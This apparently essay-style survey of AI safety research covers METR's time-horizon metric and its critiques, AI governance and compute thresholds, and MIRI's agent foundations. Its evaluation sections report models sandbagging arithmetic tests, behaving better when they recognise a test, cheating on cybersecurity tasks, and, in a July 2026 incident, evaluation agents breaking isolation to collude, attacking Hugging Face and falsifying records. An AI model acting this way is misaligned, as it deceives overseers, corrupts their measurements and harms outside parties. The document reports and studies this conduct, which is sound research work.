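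The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

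Kwa and colleagues applied the method to models going back to GPT-2, which could complete tasks of about two seconds. From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the calculation with a larger set of tasks. The estimated doubling time over the whole period hardly changed, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a little over four months.

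The time horizon quickly became an exemplar. It put weak and strong models on one scale, in units that people outside the field could understand. METR also published its data and code so that others could check the calculation and try to improve it.

### Objections and METR's replies

Critics' most common objection was that METR's tasks are unlike real jobs, and METR largely agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The people METR times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the project would often be faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

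Two studies from November 2026 suggest how large the difference can be. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, but it is so large that reading the horizon as the length of job an AI can take over would still be badly wrong.

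Others object that a 50% success rate is a low standard, since few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, and that it can't measure a 99% horizon reliably without many more very short tasks. One mislabeled or broken task could greatly change the 99% estimate. This is a reasonable defense of the trend, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular job. The low standard makes more sense for dangerous abilities, because an attacker who can try again may need to succeed only once.

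The choice of curve also affects the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to a factor of two. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) used a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold improvements on METR's scale.

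The human times are uncertain too, since some come from one or two people and others are experts' guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum writer ErnestScribbler worked out how much this affects the results. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, and a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

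These errors do not change the slope of the trend because they affect every model alike. If all the human times were 2.3 times too long, every horizon would shrink by the same factor, and models would reach a given horizon about five months later at the recent pace. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had assigned its best people to the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

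### Whether the tasks still suffice

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. Cotra (2026), who by then worked at METR, described the resulting uncertainty in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, the data hardly constrain the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

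METR published a new set of tasks on November 20, 2026, with the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had predicted a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

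The new tasks are long enough to measure this progress, but their lengths are mostly estimates. The original measure was convincing because it was based on timing people. Timing people becomes impractical when a single attempt takes weeks, since a meaningful average requires attempts by several people.

METR also added tasks that a computer can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says the staff found none of the designs useful. They rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to establish a trend, and their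 scores depend on the judges, so evaluators face the same problem that scalable oversight research was meant to solve.

### Models that recognize tests

Evaluators can in principle address saturation by writing harder tasks. It is less clear what they can do about models that can detect when they are being tested, which is partly why Shevlane and colleagues listed situational awareness among the dangerous capabilities. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

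At least some models behave differently when they recognize a test, though others may not. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI studied models that sometimes took covert actions against their instructions, and found that the models did so less often when they reasoned that they were being tested. Good behavior in such a test is therefore partly a result of the model recognizing it.

Whether a model recognizes a test matters less when evaluators are measuring its abilities, provided that it still tries its best. Apollo showed in 2024 that it may not. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic problems, along with a document saying that the developers would remove its mathematical ability if it scored too high. The model's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. Evaluators call this sandbagging. They could detect it easily here because they already knew how good the model was at arithmetic, but they would have no earlier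 score for comparison when testing a new and dangerous ability.

Evaluators have tried to make tests look more like ordinary use, and Anthropic's methods for reading a model's internal activity can detect signs that the model is treating a situation as a possible test, even when its output doesn't mention this. Both help, but more realistic tests also need more realistic tools and targets, which makes them more dangerous to run.

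### Cheating and the break-in at Hugging Face

Cheating, unlike sandbagging, makes a model look more capable than it is. In one form, which the US standards agency NIST calls solution contamination, an agent uses information that it would not have in a realistic setting, such as a published answer. Evaluators who don't notice will credit the agent with solving a problem when it found the answer by searching.

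The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a UK AISI study tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI calls its figures lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. In one case, the institute accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually used an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

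The most serious case happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had managed to communicate, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

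Evaluators normally assume that each run is independent and that the record of a run shows what happened, but neither assumption held here. The agents shared what they learned, so their runs were not separate measurements of what one agent can do. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record. Evaluators also assume that a test harms nobody outside it, and that assumption failed too.

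Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read material that no outsider could otherwise have seen. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report discloses every removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with companies and that this affected some of their decisions about the report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for deeper inquiries into whether particular training had caused the behavior and whether the developer's remedies would work.

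In Kuhn's terms, these are troublesome anomalies because they cast doubt on the instrument everyone in the field uses. Evaluators have mostly responded as Kuhn's normal scientists would, by monitoring runs, rescoring them and repairing the tasks.

### From a test result to a claim of safety

Evaluators agree that a model has a dangerous ability if it completes a task requiring that ability in a run that holds up to inspection, and another group can usually repeat the test. Outsiders can write new tasks using the shared tools in Inspect, and later work such as the time horizon built directly on the 12 tasks of 2023. The field shows most of the signs of a healthy research program, but it has no agreed standard for concluding that a model is safe when a test finds no dangerous ability.

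The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks dangerous capabilities. If an agent fails at the easy parts of a dangerous job, it probably can't do the whole job. ARC Evals reasoned roughly this way about GPT-4. The argument was fairly good when models were far below the danger threshold, even if the evaluators had used poor prompts, but it gets weaker as models improve. In 2025, AI companies stopped relying on it for some biological risks and had to argue instead that their safeguards would stop misuse. They test those safeguards by paying people to attack them, but nobody has settled how many hours of failed attacks are enough.

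If safeguards might fail, the remaining argument is that the model itself would not cause harm, and here even the statistics are demanding. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 300 independent runs. If its true rate of serious misbehavior were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a record, since

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05.$$

If a model doesn't misbehave in any of 300 test runs, the test rules out misbehavior rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. At that limit, a model that handles a million tasks a day could still misbehave about 10,000 times a day. Larger tests would lower the limit, but the calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use. If a model can usually tell a test from ordinary use, the limit applies mainly to its behavior in tests.

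NIST is similarly cautious about its own cheating figures, treating them only as a record of what its current tools detect. It has called for standard ways to find and prevent cheating, which would make scores easier to trust. Companies and governments would still have to decide what score is safe enough, and each company currently sets its own thresholds in its framework.

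## AI governance

AI governance studies the laws, institutions and norms under which people build and use AI, including how safe a system has to be and who decides. In 2017 it was barely a field. Carrick Flynn, who recruited researchers for FHI, wrote that September that most people who wanted to contribute could not yet, however talented they were, because the important questions were too tangled for newcomers to work on. For example, whether governments should make companies strictly liable for AI accidents depended on whether AI would improve steadily or in a sudden jump, how rival countries would respond, and much else that was equally unclear.

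Flynn called the missing work disentanglement research, meaning turning a confused area into separate questions that other people can answer. He considered Bostrom the best at it and said he had tried himself and failed. His advice to others was to read widely, find a topic and, more or less, do magic. In Kuhn's terms, the field had no exemplar, because people could recognize good work but couldn't learn from it how to produce more. Flynn thought most policy work should wait until someone had untangled the questions. He thought only three recommendations were safe to give governments: fund safety research, commit to the common good, and avoid an arms race. He tentatively added a fourth, joint research projects between countries.

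Some readers of Flynn's draft thought there were already enough concrete questions to study. Another reader, who followed Washington closely, objected that governments would soon make AI policy anyway, and that less careful people would advise them if the careful ones waited. Both objections have held up well, and Flynn has since marked the essay as one he no longer endorses.

### Dafoe's agenda and two institutions

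Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led FHI's work on governance, wrote the first full overview of the field. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) divided the field into three parts and compared them to the problems of building a city.

- The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel. It covers what AI systems might be able to do, when, and with what inputs.
- AI politics corresponds to the competing interests of developers, residents and businesses. It includes races between companies or countries, in which each may skimp on safety to get ahead.
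- Ideal governance corresponds to the master plan. It asks what institutions people would build for advanced AI if they could cooperate well enough.

The agenda is about fifty pages long and consists mostly of questions. One is whether a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead. Dafoe cites an economic model in which, surprisingly, competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. Another is what could persuade great powers to give up control to an international inspection agency.

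"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had suggested a first experiment for each of its problems. Dafoe had nothing comparable to offer, and he deliberately avoided saying which questions mattered most. His simplest advice was to start with whichever question appealed most. But he also said a question was tractable if a researcher could study it in isolation or reduce it to matters of fact. Few of his questions met that test. One that did was how much computing power, talent, data and money went into AI, and who had them.

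Dafoe's group became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that when the group began, the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys" that played Go and Atari games. Ten years later, companies and governments were asking its researchers for advice on their policies, and 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in one year.

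The second institution, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote for a different audience of officials concerned with national security, many of whom had no interest in superintelligence. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence services' research agency, founded it at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. CSET worked from data, such as who made which chips and where AI researchers had trained. Toner and Acharya did their study of clusters of safety papers there. Flynn also did some of his later work at CSET, where he became a research fellow, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*.

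### What the main funder could not tell its grantees

Open Philanthropy funded much of this growth without knowing what policies it wanted. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser attributed this to "sign uncertainty", meaning he didn't know whether achieving a given goal would be good or bad. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by moving AI development to countries with lower standards. Faster progress might make politics less of a struggle over limited wealth, or leave less time to prepare.

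Doubt about whether a grant will help or harm makes it much less valuable. A grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. If it also has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth only 10. Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of policy goals in 2020, so it funded research, training and institutions that might be useful whatever the goals turned out to be.

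A year later Muehlhauser was no more optimistic. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. By his account, after four years of disentanglement they agreed on very little, not even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and perhaps less than they had a few years earlier. He also found it hard to define useful research projects that someone who didn't share his concerns could carry out.

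But he did list some research since 2015 that he had found especially informative. Most of it was about forecasting AI progress. The main policy work on the list was CSET's research on who makes computer chips.

### Why chips are easier to govern

Compute governance is policy that acts on the chips and computation used to train and run AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for it, arguing that computing power has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other things AI developers need.

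1. It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large building with its own power and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The largest data centers draw over 100, and in 2023 there were only around 140 of that size.
2. It is excludable. Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for nothing, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict a new method of encryption.
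3. It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second, but nobody has a good unit for talent.
4. Few companies make it. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics chips in data centers. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones. It depends on machines that only one Dutch company, ASML, can build, after decades of development.

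Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI as follows.

| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgments, and those in the first column are less certain than they look. A satellite picture of a data center doesn't show whether its chips are training a model or serving web pages. A government could build data centers underground, and developers may learn to spread training over many small sites. The argument also matters only if computing power is important to AI. To support this, Sastry and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, and that language models improved predictably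 as training computation grew.

### How the research accumulated

In 2018, Tim Hwang wrote a paper on the idea that computing power might matter for governance. Sastry and colleagues credit him as one of the first to point this out, and Dafoe cited the paper in his agenda. Also in 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI estimated how fast the computation used in the largest training runs was growing. By 2020, other OpenAI researchers were arguing that chips are "countable, trackable, and inspectable", a remark quoted in Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*.

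Saif Khan and his colleagues at CSET then worked out which countries and companies controlled each step of the chip supply chain, from design software to finished chips. An official who wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips could see from this where a restriction would work and which allies would have to join it.

On October 7, 2022, the United States banned sales to China of the chips most useful for AI, along with much of the equipment and software for making them. The ban applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of communication with other chips, and it exempted ordinary gaming chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions that communicated just slowly enough to be legal, so a year later the government rewrote the limits. China restricted exports of raw materials for chipmaking, stockpiled equipment and continued to develop its own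 chip industry.

The research probably improved the design of the ban, a policy that officials already wanted. Matheny moved to the White House in 2021, and Khan also worked on technology policy there. But the US government had been restricting sales to the Chinese company Huawei since 2019, and it had pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's best machines out of China before CSET published its main reports. The ban's stated purpose was to hold back China's military, not to make AI safer.

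The ban also created new problems for researchers. A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips could still rent them from a cloud provider, so in 2023 Janet Egan, Lennart Heim and others proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of large customers, as banks do. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked on the harder problem of how one country could check whether another was keeping an agreement about training AI.

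1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is holding.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors take a sample of chips and check that every fingerprint matches a run the developer has declared, repeating parts of the training if necessary.
4. Governments track sales of new chips so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

Much of this needs technology that doesn't exist yet, such as chips whose records their owners can't alter. Still, Shavit's proposal depends on the supply chain findings, since step 4 would be hopeless if hundreds of companies made such chips.

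Sastry and 18 co-authors, from OpenAI, GovAI and several universities, collected this work in February 2024 and grouped possible policies by purpose. Some, such as an international register of chips, would make AI development more visible. Others, such as subsidies for universities, would change who gets computing power. A third group would enforce rules, for example by building chips that cannot connect in large numbers or by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The researchers disagreed about which of these policies would be desirable. They warned of surveillance, concentrated power and leaks of trade secrets, and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

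### A worked estimate and the legal thresholds

Governments have mostly used computing power in a simpler way, to decide which models to regulate. A rough formula for the number of operations needed to train a language model is

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when training works out how to adjust it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens,

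$$C\approx 6\times(4\times10^{11})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=3.6\times10^{25}.$$

This is close to the compute used to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. That much computation would take 16,000 chips about 65 days if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The chips would draw about 20 megawatts, based on the power consumption that Sastry and colleagues give for an H100 system. A regulator who doubted a company's compute figure could compare it with the company's chips and electricity bills.

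The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. Training the model in the example took 3.6 times as many operations as the European threshold, but about a third as many as the American one. With the same number of parameters, the model would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

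When the executive order came out, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September. The law counts later fine-tuning toward the total and requires large developers of models above the threshold to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

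### The case against thresholds

Critics object that the number of operations measures danger poorly. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, since smaller new models often outperform larger old ones. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated the same year that better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10^26 operations takes only 10^25 a little over two years later. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more ordinary models and misses dangerous ones trained with less computation.

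Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to decide which models to examine, and tests of dangerous capabilities would then show which of those need safeguards. No other measure works as well for this purpose. A company knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test, and the threshold exempts all but a few developers from the paperwork.

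The reply is convincing as long as dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive models. It doesn't address small, specialized models, which is why the executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reply is also weaker when developers improve a trained model by letting it reason longer before answering, a shift GovAI has begun to study.

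A compute threshold must also be selective, and the debate over how to set one is now precise enough for people to change each other's minds with data. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If regulators instead covered every model whose training compute was within a fixed factor of the largest run so far, the number of newly covered models would stay roughly constant, at around 15 a year. But small developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the rules applied to them, and an old model that was still dangerous could stop being covered.

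### From frontier regulation to technical AI governance

A threshold determines which models to regulate but not what to require of them. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and more than twenty co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed requirements in "Frontier AI Regulation". The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It argued that ordinary product regulation would not be enough because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and a stolen or published model can spread beyond anyone's control.

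Under the proposal, experts would set safety standards, developers would register with the government and report on their models, and a regulator would make sure developers complied, perhaps by requiring a license. The first standards would include risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny, and monitoring after release.

The license drew the most criticism. Opponents such as Jeremy Howard and Adam Thierer argued that it would protect existing companies from competition, concentrate power and invite regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. The charge was easy to believe because the companies most likely to get licenses had helped write the proposal. Limiting the license to a few very large developers answers part of the objection, but those developers are also best able to influence a regulator.

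Many of these proposals depended on methods that nobody had. "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance", published in July 2024 by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, listed the missing methods. It defined technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI, and arranged the problems in a grid. One axis lists tasks that governments or auditors might need to do, including assessing a system, getting access to it, verifying claims about it and keeping it secure. The other lists what those tasks apply to, which is data, computing power, models and deployed systems.

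Combining "verify" with "data", for example, gives the problem of how a developer could prove what a model was trained on without handing over the data. Combining "verify" with "computing power" gives problems such as how to confirm where a chip is. A computer scientist can start on either without an opinion about great-power politics. This largely solves the difficulty Muehlhauser described in 2021 of finding useful projects for people who don't share his concerns. Legislators took up the chip problem within a year. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

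### Ideal governance and the windfall clause

In 2018, Dafoe called ideal governance, the third part of his agenda, the least developed part of the field, and it still attracts much less work than the technical questions. GovAI's report on 2025 groups its research under risk management, threat modeling, US policy, economics, regulation and the governance of AI agents, with no heading for long-run institutions. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* criticizes people for proposing a Manhattan Project or an international laboratory for AI without saying how the world would get there or what would come afterwards.

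Research on ideal institutions continues. Forethought, a small research group in Oxford, studies questions such as how to stop a few people from using AI to seize power. But its researchers can't measure an ideal institution before it exists, and no official has to choose one this year.

The windfall clause was the most concrete idea from this part of the field. Dafoe had suggested in his agenda that people might agree to share future wealth while nobody yet knew who would have it. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, including Flynn and Dafoe, turned this into a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. In one illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. If world output is $100 trillion, a company earning $2 trillion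 would owe $9 billion on the middle band and $200 billion on the top one.

The main argument for a windfall clause, a company's promise to share its profits from AI if they become extremely large, is that signing costs almost nothing at first. But the promise may be hard to enforce against a company rich enough to owe the money. No leading AI company is known to have signed one. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which limited the first investors to 100 times their money and sent anything above that to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit kept a stake of about 26% instead. A nonprofit called the Windfall Trust has continued to develop ways of sharing AI's gains, but far less has been written about the clause than about computing power.

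### What ChatGPT changed

In April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that "much has changed" since his earlier uncertainty. He now had a list of goals, about half of which relied on computing power, from tracking advanced chips to installing an off switch in large data centers. He stressed that none had received enough scrutiny or was ready to put into law. He had also moved from weakly favoring subsidies for American chipmaking a year earlier to weakly opposing them.

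Researchers who had spent years without an audience suddenly found one among politicians in 2023. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* records that Senator Josh Hawley published principles for regulating AI in June 2023 and that four senators hosted nine forums on AI later that year. When asked about the past mistakes of AI safety researchers, some of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024 said the community had ignored policy for too long.

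One way to assess how much the research contributed is to compare researchers' proposals with later government policy. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, which answered a White House request of May 2023, recommended mandatory reports on large training runs and identity checks on large buyers of computing power. The executive order of October 2023 included versions of both.

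| Proposal | Researchers who made it | Laws and bills with a version of it |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | GovAI, 2023 | Executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 |
| Check who rents large amounts of computing power | Egan and Heim, 2023 | The same order, for foreign customers |
| Report serious incidents | Muehlhauser, 2023 | EU AI Act; California's SB 53 |
| Put security features on chips | Muehlhauser, 2023 | Chip Security Act, a bill |
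| License or approve frontier models | Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | MONITOR Act, a bill |

The match suggests that the research influenced policy, but some of these ideas are obvious. Airlines already report incidents and drug companies already need approval, so a legislator could have thought of incident reporting or approval requirements without reading any AI research. A threshold based on the number of training operations is better evidence, because it has no counterpart in older regulation and came from a small literature. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no such threshold. European lawmakers added one in the final negotiations of December 2023, weeks after the American order. ChatGPT seems to explain why governments acted when they did, and earlier research seems to explain some of what they chose to do. Rivalry with China explains the export controls,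 which came almost two months before ChatGPT.

Politics later determined which rules lasted. Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before signing SB 53. After revoking Biden's order, Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved customers in China. Berger and Oehlsen observe in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that as AI became more valuable, well-financed opposition to many safety efforts appeared.

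Researchers have had more influence on the details of European law. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* says the institute's director, Christoph Winter, was a legal adviser on the code of practice that shows companies how to comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

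*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest toward licensing by requiring approval before an advanced model's release, while a draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None is law. Anderljung and his co-authors had described a similar structure three years earlier, but AI companies and governments had since adopted much of it, so the bills' drafters may never have needed the paper.

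### What counts as a result

Muehlhauser opened his 2020 account with a case in which policy research clearly and measurably succeeded. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two foundations funded research on the risk that its nuclear weapons would be lost or stolen. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who were already working on a similar plan, and Carter helped draft the law that followed. The law created and funded a program that had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

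AI governance has nothing like this yet. AI law is recent, and a proposal's adoption is little evidence that it was right. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, and neither its signing nor its repeal showed whether the research behind it was correct.

Factual findings are easier to judge. Amodei and Hernandez estimated in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs doubled every three and a half months. Later researchers, with more systems and more years of data, estimated a doubling time of about six months for notable systems, and policy papers now use that estimate. Claims about who can make a chipmaking machine can also be checked and corrected. The tools of technical governance can be tested too. For example, researchers can try to fool a method for locating a chip and see whether it still works.

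These standards do not cover which policies to want. *Advanced AI governance*, a review of the literature, aims to "disentangle and consolidate the field", years after Flynn asked for that. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while governments build up the ability to act later. Others want an international agreement to stop AI development, or want the United States to win the race. Policy views differ even on computing power, where researchers share many facts, such as Nvidia's market share. AI Futures Project finds one camp that would tighten export controls to deny China chips and another that would remove them to keep China dependent on American ones.

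## Agent foundations and eliciting latent knowledge, two theoretical programs that stayed small

AI governance grew even though its researchers disagreed about which policies they wanted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the older of the two institutes that made up AI safety in 2014, doubted that technical work could succeed with such basic questions unsettled. It thought people lacked the concepts even to state the problem of aligning a superintelligent machine, and it hoped to find them through mathematics, in work that became known as agent foundations. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) later took a similarly theoretical approach to getting a neural network to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. Both programs had able researchers and years of funding, but neither grew into a large field.

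### MIRI's agenda and an agent that trusts itself

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) chose problems that mathematicians could start on at once, that few others were studying, and that would help people align AI systems rather than just make them more capable. They also wanted problems that people couldn't safely leave to AI systems. For example, a system with reasons to deceive its programmers shouldn't be relied on to work out how to remove those reasons.

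MIRI compared its aim to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but Shannon's description gave programmers something to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description of general intelligence.

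One of its problems concerns an agent that builds a smarter successor. The agent can't work out everything the successor will do, since it would then be just as smart. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, perhaps by arguing that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules out this argument in formal logic. Let $T$ be a system of logic that includes arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ mean "$T$ can prove $P$". Then

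$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

An agent that accepts "whatever I can prove is true" for every statement can prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2. A consistent agent that relies on proof can fully trust only successors that use a weaker logic than its own, so each generation would have to reason less powerfully than the last.

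MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that real agents would reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but the same difficulty had appeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability. MIRI also worked on designing an agent that doesn't resist correction, and on how a machine should make decisions when others can predict them.

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called the purpose of such work "deconfusion", which means enabling people to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, but a student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

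### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Mathematicians are fairly confident of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, although nobody has proved it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of partial confidence. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This fact follows logically from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and under the rules of probability, a conclusion must be at least as likely as anything that implies it. A perfectly rational reasoner would therefore already be certain of every digit of π.

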